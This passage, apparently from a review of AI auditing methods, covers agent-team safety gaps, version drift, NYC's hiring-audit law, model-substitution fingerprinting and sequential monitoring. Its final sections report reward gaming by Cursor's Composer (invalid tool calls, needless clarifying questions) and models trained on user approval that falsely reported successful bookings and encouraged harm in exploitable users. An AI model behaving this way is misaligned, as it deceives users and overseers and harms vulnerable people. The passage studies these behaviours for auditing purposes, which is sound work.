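Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Some that claimed to audit a system measured only the model. For instance, one study of skin cancer detection software reported figures such as the share of cancers the model caught, which do not show how the software works in a clinic. Audits that covered several AI systems usually examined the supplier's and the customer's risks separately, and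 the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

The review also cites the count mentioned earlier, in which most responsible AI measures target the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that a fair dataset does not guarantee a fair system. The count shows where auditors look but not where faults occur, and a heavy focus on models would be sensible if most faults began there. The review's search also ended two years ago, before much of the recent work on AI agents.

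### Teams of agents built from one model

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that a whole can behave worse than its parts. The evidence is clear because all the parts were copies of the same model. The researchers gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not message one another.

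One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 each, that would cost an average of $1,080 per patient before any other expenses. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

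Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, wrote programs that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The second job was to write a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety than single agents, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An auditor who had tested only single agents would have missed these gaps, and one who had tested teams on the sepsis job could not have predicted the results on the news job.

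Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a dangerous fault they saw. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's programs caught 24 points more sepsis cases than a team's. That advantage fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news job, the same adjustment only reduced the advantage from 12 points to 10, so most of that gap needs another explanation. The researchers didn't control which teams tested their programs, so the evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

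In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each agent's part of the work before the agent could finish, much like a component audit. This remedy did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis job, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. It also helped on the news job, though Opus 4.6 still had a gap of 8 points.

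All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently. The researchers also chose these two jobs because earlier work had found a gap between teams and single agents on them. The study is therefore strong evidence that large gaps exist, but it can't show how common they are.

### The cost of testing combinations

Advocates of component audits can fairly reply that nobody has time to test every combination. Suppose a system has four parts, such as a model, a system prompt, a memory and a filter, and each has five possible settings. The auditor can test them all together, or start from the usual settings and change one part at a time:

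```
every combination:       5 × 5 × 5 × 5  = 625 tests
one change at a time:    1 + (4 × 4)    =  17 tests
```

If each test takes 30 runs, about as many as Srinivasan and colleagues used, testing every combination takes 18,750 runs and changing one part at a time takes 510. With ten parts, there are almost ten million combinations to test, while changing one part at a time takes only 41 tests.

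A compromise is to test every pair of settings from two different parts. If each part's settings are numbered from 0 to 4, this takes 25 tests, one for each choice of *a* and *b*, the settings of the first two parts. The third part's setting is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 5, and the fourth's is the remainder when *a* + 2*b* is divided by 5. These tests include all 150 possible pairs, while changing one part at a time covers only 54.

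With eight more tests than the method that uses the fewest, an auditor can therefore find any failure that always occurs when two particular settings are combined. But these tests cover only a fifth of the possible combinations of three settings, and OpenAI named three changes in its account of the GPT-4o update. Real systems are also harder to test, because a system prompt can contain any text and a failure that happens only occasionally requires many runs of each combination.

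Engineers avoid much of this testing by setting strict conditions on how parts may be used together. A manufacturer can certify a bolt for loads up to a stated limit, and the machine's designer must keep the load within it. Some properties of software also combine predictably. Differential privacy, for example, sets a limit, ε, on how much any one person's record can affect what a database reveals, and a smaller ε means more privacy. As Dwork and Ilvento explain, if one release of data has a limit of ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have a limit of at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the people responsible did not coordinate. An auditor can therefore check each release separately and add the limits.

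Designers can also set up a system so that fair parts stay fair when combined. In the advertising example, the website could choose at random which advertiser may bid for each slot and let only that advertiser decide whether to use it. Two fair advertisers would then remain fair together, though the website would show fewer advertisements. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that two fair hiring tools like those in the first example can be combined safely if they decide independently and each gives every applicant at least a 50% chance. Using both then keeps the chances of similar applicants as close as the standard requires. The tools in that example did not decide independently, because they made identical decisions about group B.

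Conditions of this kind can also apply to AI agents. If all of an agent's actions go through a permission system that blocks file deletion, the agent can't delete files, whatever its prompt, memory or model. An auditor can check the permission system alone, provided the agent has no way around it.

Such conditions are much harder to set for what a model learns or writes. In subliminal learning, the same list of numbers can pass on a trait to one model but not to another. Whether training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned can depend on the requests that come with the code. Nobody knows how to give a dataset or a prompt a rating, like a bolt's, that holds for every model that might use it.

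Industries that certify parts also test the assembled product. Davis and colleagues describe aerospace audits in which independent auditors follow a traceable process and must test the whole system for system-level faults. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of failed integration. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues say the main causes included an inadequately reviewed change to the control software and a lack of pilot training in handling the resulting errors.

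### Finding out how common strong interactions are

Existing evidence can't show how often separate checks fail, because researchers mostly studied cases they already had reason to find interesting. The GPT-4o update became known because it went wrong, and Wang and colleagues examined only one commercial system in detail. A better study would start with a random sample of ordinary updates that changed several parts at once.

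For each update, the developer would build every combination of old and new parts, which means eight versions if three parts changed. Researchers would run the same tests on all eight and compare the full update's results with those predicted by adding up the effects of the separate changes. They would have to decide in advance what to measure and how large a gap between the actual and predicted results counts as a strong interaction. The measurements should include some that played no part in the decision to release the update, such as sycophancy in the case of the April 2025 update.

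The most useful result would be how often the prediction was wrong, either because an update predicted to pass failed as a whole or because one predicted to fail passed. If there were no errors in 60 updates, the true error rate would probably be below 5%, since a 5% rate would produce that result only about one time in twenty. Auditors could then reasonably check most parts separately. If the errors were concentrated in one kind of change, such as new reward signals, auditors could reserve joint tests for those changes.

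Such a study would need a lot of data. In a balanced experiment with two changes, measuring the interaction takes about four times as many runs as measuring the average effect of one change with the same precision. To study teams of agents, researchers would also need to choose jobs at random and use models from several developers. To study hiring, they would need to send the same applicants through the tools that employers use. Researchers could do some of this without the companies' help, but only developers have the old checkpoints, reward signals and memory systems needed to rebuild past updates.

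## How long does an audit finding stay true?

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, so even a thorough joint audit of the update would soon have described a model that nobody was using. The finding would still have been true of the saved checkpoint, but it would have given ChatGPT's users no information about the service they were using.

Auditors disagree about whether a finding should describe one version of a model, a family of models, or a service. A finding about one version is precise, but it loses its value when the company replaces that version. A finding about a family may outlast any one model, but somebody has to show that the newest model resembles the rest. A finding about a service covers what people use, but the company can change the service overnight and keep the name.

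They also disagree about who can tell when a finding has lapsed. The company that runs a model knows when it changes something, but the auditor, the regulator and the customer often don't. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, but that works only if somebody notices the failure.

### One audit, repeated over thirteen months

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one audit to see how well its results would last. A language model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled two genders and six origins. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The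 audit used 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025 and on six in September 2026. Five weeks later, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. By then, most of the models from the first audit were gone:

| Model audited in 2025 | What became of it | Extra for elite founders | Successor's extra, September 2026 |
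|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | still available, with shutdown set for January 2027 | €16,950, then €12,966 a year later | €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | shut down in June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | withdrawn in May 2026 from the service used for the audit | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | retired in May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The extra is the difference between the average investments in the two groups of founders, counting a rejection as zero. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. When Facchini tried the six pitches on six models, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to follow over time, and does not claim that it is unfair, since an elite degree is not a legally protected trait and investors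 may have reasons to value it.

The preference changed in form as well as size. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders seven percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the elite group's advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement, although the total gap had more than doubled. Of the changes in elite preference between a model and its successor, only DeepSeek's remained significant after Facchini corrected for the number of comparisons.

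The changes in GPT-4.1 are more surprising, because Facchini requested the same dated version and sent exactly the same prompts both times. The preference for elite founders shrank by about a fifth relative to the spread of the amounts. A preference for French names over white American ones disappeared, and penalties for British and Chinese universities became smaller. Taken together, Facchini's nine measured effects differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test.

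Other results from the study make this hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, a bigger change than GPT-4.1's fall from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year. Facchini reran each model only once, so we can't tell how much a model varies between runs when its provider has changed nothing. Facchini's 2025 records also don't show which model the service reported using. The study is good evidence that a year-old number can mislead, but weaker evidence that OpenAI changed GPT-4.1.

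### Version drift, product drift and evidence anchoring

Facchini distinguishes two ways a finding can go out of date. One is version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI warns in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure, which happen a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model.

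In product drift, the provider removes the model or puts a different one behind the same name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's answers don't show it, so an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell the two kinds of drift apart. Facchini can't say which, if either, affected GPT-4.1.

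Providers give some warning before they retire a model, but none promises as much as a year. For generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice and Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models, states two to three weeks, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. Facchini could compare the stated notice with the actual notice for two models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411, and both got three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for GPT-4.1. Providers can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and none of the public contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

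According to Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, how long a finding stays useful depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite founders seems to belong to the class, perhaps because the models learned from similar records of past investments. But each measurement of it applies to one model, which the provider can change at will, so the measurement can become outdated even though the bias remains. A fund that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not have this problem, because it would decide when to change the model.

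The theory suggests two remedies. Auditors could test a whole class of models, including each new version, or providers could give customers more control through stable versions, binding notice periods and a label on every answer identifying the model that produced it. Facchini worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those data fit it but don't test it independently. The prediction that the preference would appear with every pitch was fixed before the third round, and it mostly held.

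Auditing a class of models helps with some standards more than others. Facchini's results give an investor reason to expect that the next model will also favour elite founders. But they can't show whether that model would meet a numerical limit such as the four-fifths rule, because the size of the preference varied so much. Even if every earlier model passed, a new one can introduce a fault that none of them had.

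### New York City's one-year rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and how often the tool selected people from each group or gave them high scores. It must also publish the tool's "distribution date", which the city's rule defines as the day the employer began using the tool, not the day a version was released.

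Nothing on this list identifies the model inside the tool, and the rule does not specify whether replacing that model makes it a new tool. A supplier could switch models a week after the audit, and the employer's published summary would look the same for the rest of the year.

Even a new audit can miss such a switch. An employer with enough records from its own use of the tool must base the audit on real applicants rather than test data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that there is no specific requirement about which historical data to use. Suppose a tool selects women at 95% of the men's rate for 35 months, and a new model then selects them at 70% of the men's rate for one month. If the number of applicants and the men's rate stay constant, an audit of all three years gives

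```
(35 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.70) / 36 ≈ 0.94
```

The tool comfortably passes the four-fifths rule on its pooled historical data, but the model now in use fails it. Splitting the data by model version would reveal the failure.

A bad audit result has no automatic consequences under this law either. DCWP says employers need not take any specific action in response, though other laws still forbid discrimination. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York State's comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

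The yearly rule has one strength, because anyone can compare the date of an audit with today's date without help from the company that supplies the model.

### Detecting a silent substitution

Some customers reach a model through a gateway, a company that resells access to many providers' models. A gateway can save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B.

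Zhang, Zhang and Qin detect model substitutions by asking for random numbers and strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each one produces certain digits and patterns too often, which serves as a fingerprint. The auditor collects answers from a trusted source of the model and from likely substitutes, calculates how many queries a reliable test needs, and then queries the suspected service.

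The method can also detect a gateway that substitutes the cheaper model only some of the time. When 30% of requests went to another model, it detected the substitution in 85% of tests on average and wrongly flagged an honest service in 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that the method could tell apart well enough. Partial substitution can matter a lot. If the audited model fails 1% of the time and the substitute 11%, sending 30% of requests to the substitute raises the overall failure rate to 4%.

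In a live check, the method flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to how the providers ran the model, such as storing its weights at lower precision. An audit of a model on one provider's computers may therefore not describe the same model on another provider's.

A changed fingerprint is a reason to recheck the old finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong. The test also needs a trusted source for comparison. If the original developer changes the model, the auditor needs a fingerprint collected before the change. A dishonest gateway might also pass the test, because other researchers have shown that a weaker model can be trained to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

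### Watching a system without constant false alarms

An auditor who can't find out when a model changes can watch its behaviour instead, but random variation makes this difficult. In an example New York City provides with its rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which is 79% of the rate for the most-selected group and just below the four-fifths threshold. Selecting one more woman would have raised the figure to 90%, so an auditor who saw that change from one month to the next would learn very little about the tool.

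Ordinary statistical tests account for chance correctly only if the auditor decides in advance when to look. Errors accumulate over repeated tests, as they do at an update gate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on new data from a good system every day for 30 days, has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the new data, makes that chance rise more slowly but doesn't solve the problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

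An e-process avoids this. It is a running score of the evidence that a system breaks its standard, and it works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the system is failing. The odds are set so that, if the system meets the standard, the gambler can't expect to end with more than $1, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

The gambler therefore rarely gets rich by luck. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were more than 5%, a gambler who planned to stop at $20 would have more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, but the odds keep that average from exceeding $1. So an auditor who raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so falsely, however often they check it. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

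For example, suppose a standard permits a chatbot to fail 1% of the time, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the score by how likely that result is at a 3% rate, divided by how likely it is at 1%:

```
start:          score = 1
each failure:   multiply by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3
each success:   multiply by 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98
raise the alarm when the score reaches 20
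```

If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. One failure triples the score, and about 54 successes cancel that out. Seven failures in 230 answers bring the score to about 23, which sets off the alarm. Two failures in 230 answers bring it to about 0.09.

To find out how long detection usually takes, the auditor can use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

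```
growth per answer at a 3% rate = 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132
answers needed                 ≈ ln 20 / 0.0132 ≈ 230
```

The average is a little higher in practice, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually takes the score past 20. A worse fault triggers the alarm sooner, after about 33 answers at a 10% failure rate by the same calculation.

This simple version is slow to detect a failure rate that is above the limit but well below 3%. At 2%, it needs about 1,500 answers, and below roughly 1.8% the score tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound. It is also slow when the system starts well and gets worse later, which is the change someone checking an old finding needs to detect. After 1,000 answers at the permitted rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.0001. If the failure rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 930 more answers instead of 230.

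Zhou and colleagues address both weaknesses. They estimate the failure rate as results arrive and bet on the estimate instead of a fixed 3%. They also divide the initial stake among many bets that start at different times, so some of it is still untouched when a change occurs. Using both made their adaptive tests best at detecting failures.

Monitoring several groups of users takes more data, because each group adds another chance of a false alarm. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, describe the usual solution of multiplying the alarm threshold by the number of groups. With ten groups, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 200, and detecting a 3% failure rate in one group takes about 400 answers from that group. When many groups are affected at once, combining their evidence can be much faster. Bharti and colleagues designed a test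 that gains this speed and is almost as fast as the usual solution when only one group is affected.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) had already applied this kind of betting to changes in language models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, scores both answers for something such as toxicity, and bets that the scores differ. The researchers removed the safety training from three small models in stages and tested whether the method detected the changes. For Llama 3, it detected almost 80% of even the slightest changes, with false alarms below 5%. It typically needed hundreds of prompts.

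That test compares a model with its predecessor rather than with a standard, so it can also flag improvements, although auditors can set it to ignore small changes. It also needs answers from the original model. Three of Facchini's four original models were no longer available in the same way a year later. An auditor can save a model's answers while the model is available, but can't test it on new questions afterwards.

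### Choosing the next test from the last result

Monitoring random answers is a slow way to find a fault that affects only a few users. A human tester who saw a chatbot fail on a chemistry question would try more chemistry questions. Ordinary statistical methods don't handle this well, because the tester chooses questions based on earlier results. An e-process allows it, because each bet can depend on past results.

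Zhou and colleagues use this to run two tests at once. The first measures the evidence against the claim that the system performs well enough for every group of inputs above a certain size. The second measures the evidence against the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will find a failing group. The system fails the audit if the first test's score reaches 20, and passes if the second's does. Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor can't pass a system in any meaningful way before using up a number of tests fixed in advance.

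One test of the method used an AI tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 tests, far fewer than 230, because the faults were much larger than a rise from 1% to 3%.

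In the same simulation, auditors who spread their tests evenly over known groups often passed systems that had a failing group. These passes were technically correct, because they meant only that the auditor's own strategy would not find a fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass supports a conclusion about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group. A published audit should therefore explain how the auditor searched.

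### Updates that keep the audited property

Auditors would need fewer new audits if they could predict which updates leave a finding true. An earlier theory allowed an update only if the new model made the same decisions as the old one on a chosen set of cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the set would have to be so large that the model could hardly change.

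An audit finding can stay true even when a model's individual decisions change. For example, an audit might measure statistical parity, the difference between the rates at which a model accepts people from two groups. If a hiring tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the difference is ten percentage points. A new version that accepts 60 of the men and 50 of the women has the same difference, even if it rejects many of the people the first version accepted. The finding stays true after any update that keeps the difference the same.

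In Ajarra and Basu's method, the company gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the class of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current difference and looks for models in that class that have the same difference. They call a class weakly auditable if the auditor can reliably find one such model, and strongly auditable if the auditor can find them all. A company that wants a single replacement needs only weak auditability, while one that wants to update freely needs strong auditability.

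The number of samples an auditor needs depends on how varied the permitted updates are. By a standard calculation for a finite list of models, an auditor can estimate one model's acceptance rate for one group to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, from 738 people. Doing this for 1,000 candidate models at once takes about 2,120 people, less than three times as many.

Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension for infinite classes, where the number of models can't indicate how many samples an audit needs. It measures how flexibly the models in a class can vary in the audited difference, and weak auditing takes more samples as it rises. It is related to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many cases a class of models can label in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu prove that any finite class is auditable in both senses, but that neither guarantee holds for every class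 of unlimited flexibility.

This theory could support an update gate for a hiring tool whose supplier chooses among a few simple models. It offers less to users of commercial language models, because the company has to say in advance what it might change to, and the providers Facchini describes often don't announce a change until it happens, if they announce it at all. Like any update gate, this one would protect only what the auditor measured, so a hiring tool could keep the same difference between men and women while becoming much worse at recognising good applicants.

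### Fixed dates, triggers and constant monitoring

Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces a retirement, redirects a name to another model, or changes the identifying code attached to its answers. This avoids much of the waste of yearly audits, which may examine an unchanged tool and miss a new one for months. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, a yearly audit will find it after six months on average. A triggered audit can find it before anyone uses the new version, but only if the change sets off the trigger. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the service reported the same model name, so a trigger based on the name would have missed the change.

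Each approach needs different records:

| Approach | Unannounced changes | Main weakness | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | found at the next audit | long delays | the exact version and settings tested, and which version produced each part of the data |
| Audits after changes | missed | relies on the provider | the version behind every answer, and dated notices of changes |
| Constant monitoring | found once enough failures occur | slow for rare failures | inputs, answers, and whether each answer was right, with the version and time |

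All three also need a record of the audit itself. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the original files still existed.

Few developers seem to keep the records that monitoring needs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. Only 2.1% of the calls to these tools concerned fairness, and developers generally did not log fairness measurements. Commercial developers may keep better records, but outsiders can't assume that they do.

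The choice between monitoring and repeat audits depends partly on how many decisions a system makes. Monitoring a chatbot that has thousands of conversations a day could reveal a rise in failures from 1% to 3% within hours, if someone can judge the answers that quickly. Detecting the same rise takes about 230 decisions, and a small employer might not have that many applicants in a year, so it would do better with an audit after each change and a yearly one in case the supplier doesn't report a change. Monitoring is also a poor way to detect rare harms. Noticing a rise from one failure in 10,000 answers to three would take about 23,000 answers, and a targeted audit might find the fault much sooner.

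Nobody has yet compared the three approaches on the same systems. Researchers could do so by running the same set of tests on several commercial models every day for a year, in random order, and recording every version label and announcement. They should also test an unchanged open-weight model on their own computers to measure how much results vary by chance. They could then calculate when each approach would have detected each harmful change, how many false alarms it would have raised and what it would have cost.

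If nearly all harmful changes followed an announcement or a new version label, it would be enough to audit after each announcement or new label. If many came without warning, auditors would need to monitor for common failures and run regular targeted audits for rare ones. Yearly audits alone would be adequate only if harmful changes were rare, or too small to affect whether a system meets its standard.

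## What can an auditor compare a system with once it has changed its users?

An auditor who tests every version of a system on the day of its release can still miss a change in the system's users. A news app that learns from clicks may give its readers a taste for the stories it shows most, then learn from that new taste. Each version would predict clicks well, but testing any single version would not show that readers want different stories than they did before they had the app.

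Auditors disagree about whether to audit one version of a system or the whole feedback loop over time, including its effects on users. A single version is easier to audit because it stays fixed, while auditing the loop is harder because elections, fashions and other apps also change users' tastes. Those who favor auditing the whole loop reply that an audit of one version can't detect a gradual shift in users. The EU's AI Act partly supports their view, since it requires developers of some high-risk systems to limit harmful feedback loops. But to show that a system has changed its users, an auditor has to know what they would have been like without it.

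### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the mathematics of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers usually judge a model by its average error on a fixed set of data. When predictions are performative, each model produces its own data, so Perdomo and colleagues use a different measure:

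```
performative risk = a model's average error on the data that result from using it
```

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model.

Suppose a news app rates stories from calm (0) upwards to sensational, and readers' average taste is 1 plus half the rating of what the app last showed. After each round, the app retrains to match their taste:

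```
readers' taste   = 1 + ½ × (what the app last showed)
next story shown = readers' taste

0 → 1 → 1.5 → 1.75 → 1.875 → … → 2
```

The loop settles at 2, because readers who see stories rated 2 have a taste of 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. An auditor who arrives after that finds that the stories match readers' taste exactly. The auditor can discover that the app has doubled its readers' taste for sensational news only by comparing them with people who have never used it, whose taste is still 1.

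Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

```
ε < γ / β
```

Here ε measures how strongly people respond: it is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings move by one unit. A large γ means that the error rises steeply as the model moves away from its best settings, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the news example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is ½, so the distance to the stable value of 2 halves each time. If readers responded three times as strongly, the app would go from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and never settle.

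A retraining loop can also alternate forever. Suppose an app forecasts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast probability is one half or more. A forecast of 0 brings a jam, so the app retrains to forecast 1. That empties the road, so the app retrains to forecast 0 again, and every forecast is wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining has no guarantee of settling if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Large neural networks do not meet the assumption about γ, so an auditor can't use the theorem to show that a chatbot's loop will settle.

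A settled loop is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple formula for a case with two types of people, illustrated here with invented numbers. Among one type of borrower, 70% would default if the bank predicted 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual default rate by a fifth of a point. The stable model predicts that 75% will default, and 75% do. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, and 76.7% default. Its exaggerated prediction pushes more of these borrowers into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict and lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, including in some cases where retraining reliably leads to it.

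An auditor therefore can't rely on stability or optimality. In the news example, the model that shows stories rated 2 is both stable and optimal, because performative risk measures only the model's errors, not its effects on people. If the standard concerns people's interests, the auditor has to measure those separately.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, the code editor mentioned earlier, runs one of the fastest known loops of this kind. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

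```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer that they didn't want, assuming the number of requests stayed the same.

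In March 2026 the company described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights to raise the reward.
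4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users.

Frequent updates help because the training works best on reactions to the current model rather than an older one. They also mean that a four-week audit could span more than 130 checkpoints.

Cursor ran a randomised A/B test in which only some users got the improved Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The trial compared two versions of Composer, so it can't show how either version has changed the way people program.

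Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, but does not explain how it noticed the problem. Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. Without the change, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

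Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a greater risk in live training than in simulations but is less likely to succeed, because real users who are trying to get something done will object. They liken each attempt at gaming to a bug report. This is plausible for code, since users usually notice when a program does not work. But in the one case where Cursor explains how it noticed the problem, it did so through its own monitoring. Users who answered unnecessary clarifying questions may not have known that anything was wrong.

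### When users reward the fault

The claim is weaker where people like the bad behaviour. Users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the GPT-4o update that flattered them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go by training models on approval from simulated users. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round it talked with users played by another model, which gave a simulated thumbs up or down. Training then made the approved answers more likely.

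In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapist's users easy to exploit and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their self-descriptions and encouraged harm only when talking to them. An auditor who drew 100 of these users at random would have a 13% chance of missing the 2% entirely, and a benchmark of standard questions might miss them however long it was. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

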